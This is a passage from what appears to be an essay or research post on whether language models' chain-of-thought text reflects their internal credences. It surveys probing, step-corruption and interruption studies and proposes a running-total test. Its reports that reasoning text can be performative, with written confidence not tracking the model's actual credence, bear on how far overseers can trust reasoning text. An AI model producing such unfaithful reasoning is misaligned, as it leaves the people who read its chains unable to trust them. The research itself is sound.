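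Other probes seem to show that answers emerge very late. *exploring belief states in llm chains of thought*, a blog post about Gemma-3 27B, reports that linear probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260. Those probes read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes failed on their models too, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. The answers may therefore seem to emerge late partly because the probes were limited, although the blog post also used harder questions than those in MMLU.

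A successful probe can mislead as well. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal numbers must encode that name, whatever it eventually concludes. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the chain would mention and another to predict the final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, which is close to chance.

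This casts doubt on probes that succeed only in the last few tokens before an answer, but it is less of a problem for the MMLU results. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking switched on, using a probe that took the whole chain so far as input. They found the final answer much easier to decode than the next candidate. The two experiments differ in model, task and probe, so nobody yet knows which difference matters.

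Interrupting the chain and asking the model is simpler. *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues, 2025) did this on a logical problem to find which parts of a chain influence the answer. One objection, from the blog post on Gemma, is that a model might recognise the test and report a merely plausible confidence. Interrupting may also cause the model to form an answer it did not yet have.

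In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps beyond 70–85% of the chain's length had little or negative effect on the answer. Earlier steps can affect the answer and still be biased. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) found that the probabilities a model gives when answering without a chain of thought affect both the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning.

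Reasoning text can even help a model without being good reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) cites an experiment in which chains of thought that made no sense still improved performance on certain tasks. The looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compute their answers by repeatedly updating internal states, and any reasoning text is an optional readout of those states. The natural measure of how much such a model thinks is therefore the number of loops.

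None of this invalidates the comparison, because logical induction concerns credences and doesn't require a reasoner to explain them. If raising the budget improves a model's answers and stated probabilities, the extra computation helped, however poorly the text describes it. But it is a problem for experiments that infer credences from the text, such as He and colleagues', whose Martingale Scores came from a judge that read each chain. Suppose a model's credence in its answer is high from the start, but its chain reads as if that credence were rising gradually. The judge will record a rise, say from 0.6 to 0.9, and the positive slope will reflect the style of writing rather than a change in the model's credence. The performative chains on MMLU suggest that this can happen with recall questions, though nobody has checked whether it happened with the forecasting and value questions that He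 and colleagues used.

### Questions that mix deduction with facts

Logical induction deals only with logical uncertainty, but few of the tests do.

| Questions | What the answer depends on besides deduction |
|---|---|
| Running totals, logic puzzles, switch puzzles, route-finding | Nothing, because the prompt contains every fact |
| Competition mathematics | Mathematics the model has learned, and perhaps a memory of the problem itself |
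| GPQA Diamond | Scientific facts the model may not know |
| TriviaQA, SimpleQA | Almost entirely recall |
| Forecasting, paper review | Events and human decisions that nothing in the prompt settles |
| Agent tasks | What the agent observes as it works |

Recall is an awkward case for the comparison because a tester usually can't tell whether a fact is stored in a model's weights. If it is, a longer search might bring it out, much as calculation brings out a digit of pi.

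A mixed question can still be useful if the tester changes only the budget, but it is harder to tell whether a change in the credence was an improvement. Suppose the evidence in a prompt supports a credence of exactly 0.7 in some event, and thinking moves a model from 0.9 to 0.7. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The 0.04 reduction comes from removing logical error, and the remaining 0.21 is empirical uncertainty that the model can't remove. Because outcomes vary by chance, a tester would need about 84 independent questions before the average improvement reached two standard errors, even if thinking helped this much on every question. Comparing the model's credence with the exact calculation, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* did, removes that noise.

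The running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues isolates logical uncertainty best. The word list is random, so the model can't have memorised the answers, and the instructions leave nothing to plan. Extra computation helped a great deal. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four additions in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. But the researchers measured only accuracy.

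The same task could also test credences. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that the total for 100 words is above zero. If it has no time to look up any numbers, the right credence is about 50%. If it has added the first 50 and reached 400, the right credence is about 84%, because the remaining 50 numbers have an expected total of zero and a standard deviation of about 406. Once it has added all 100, the right credence is 0% or 100%. A tester could calculate the right credence at every stage and compare it with the one the model reports.
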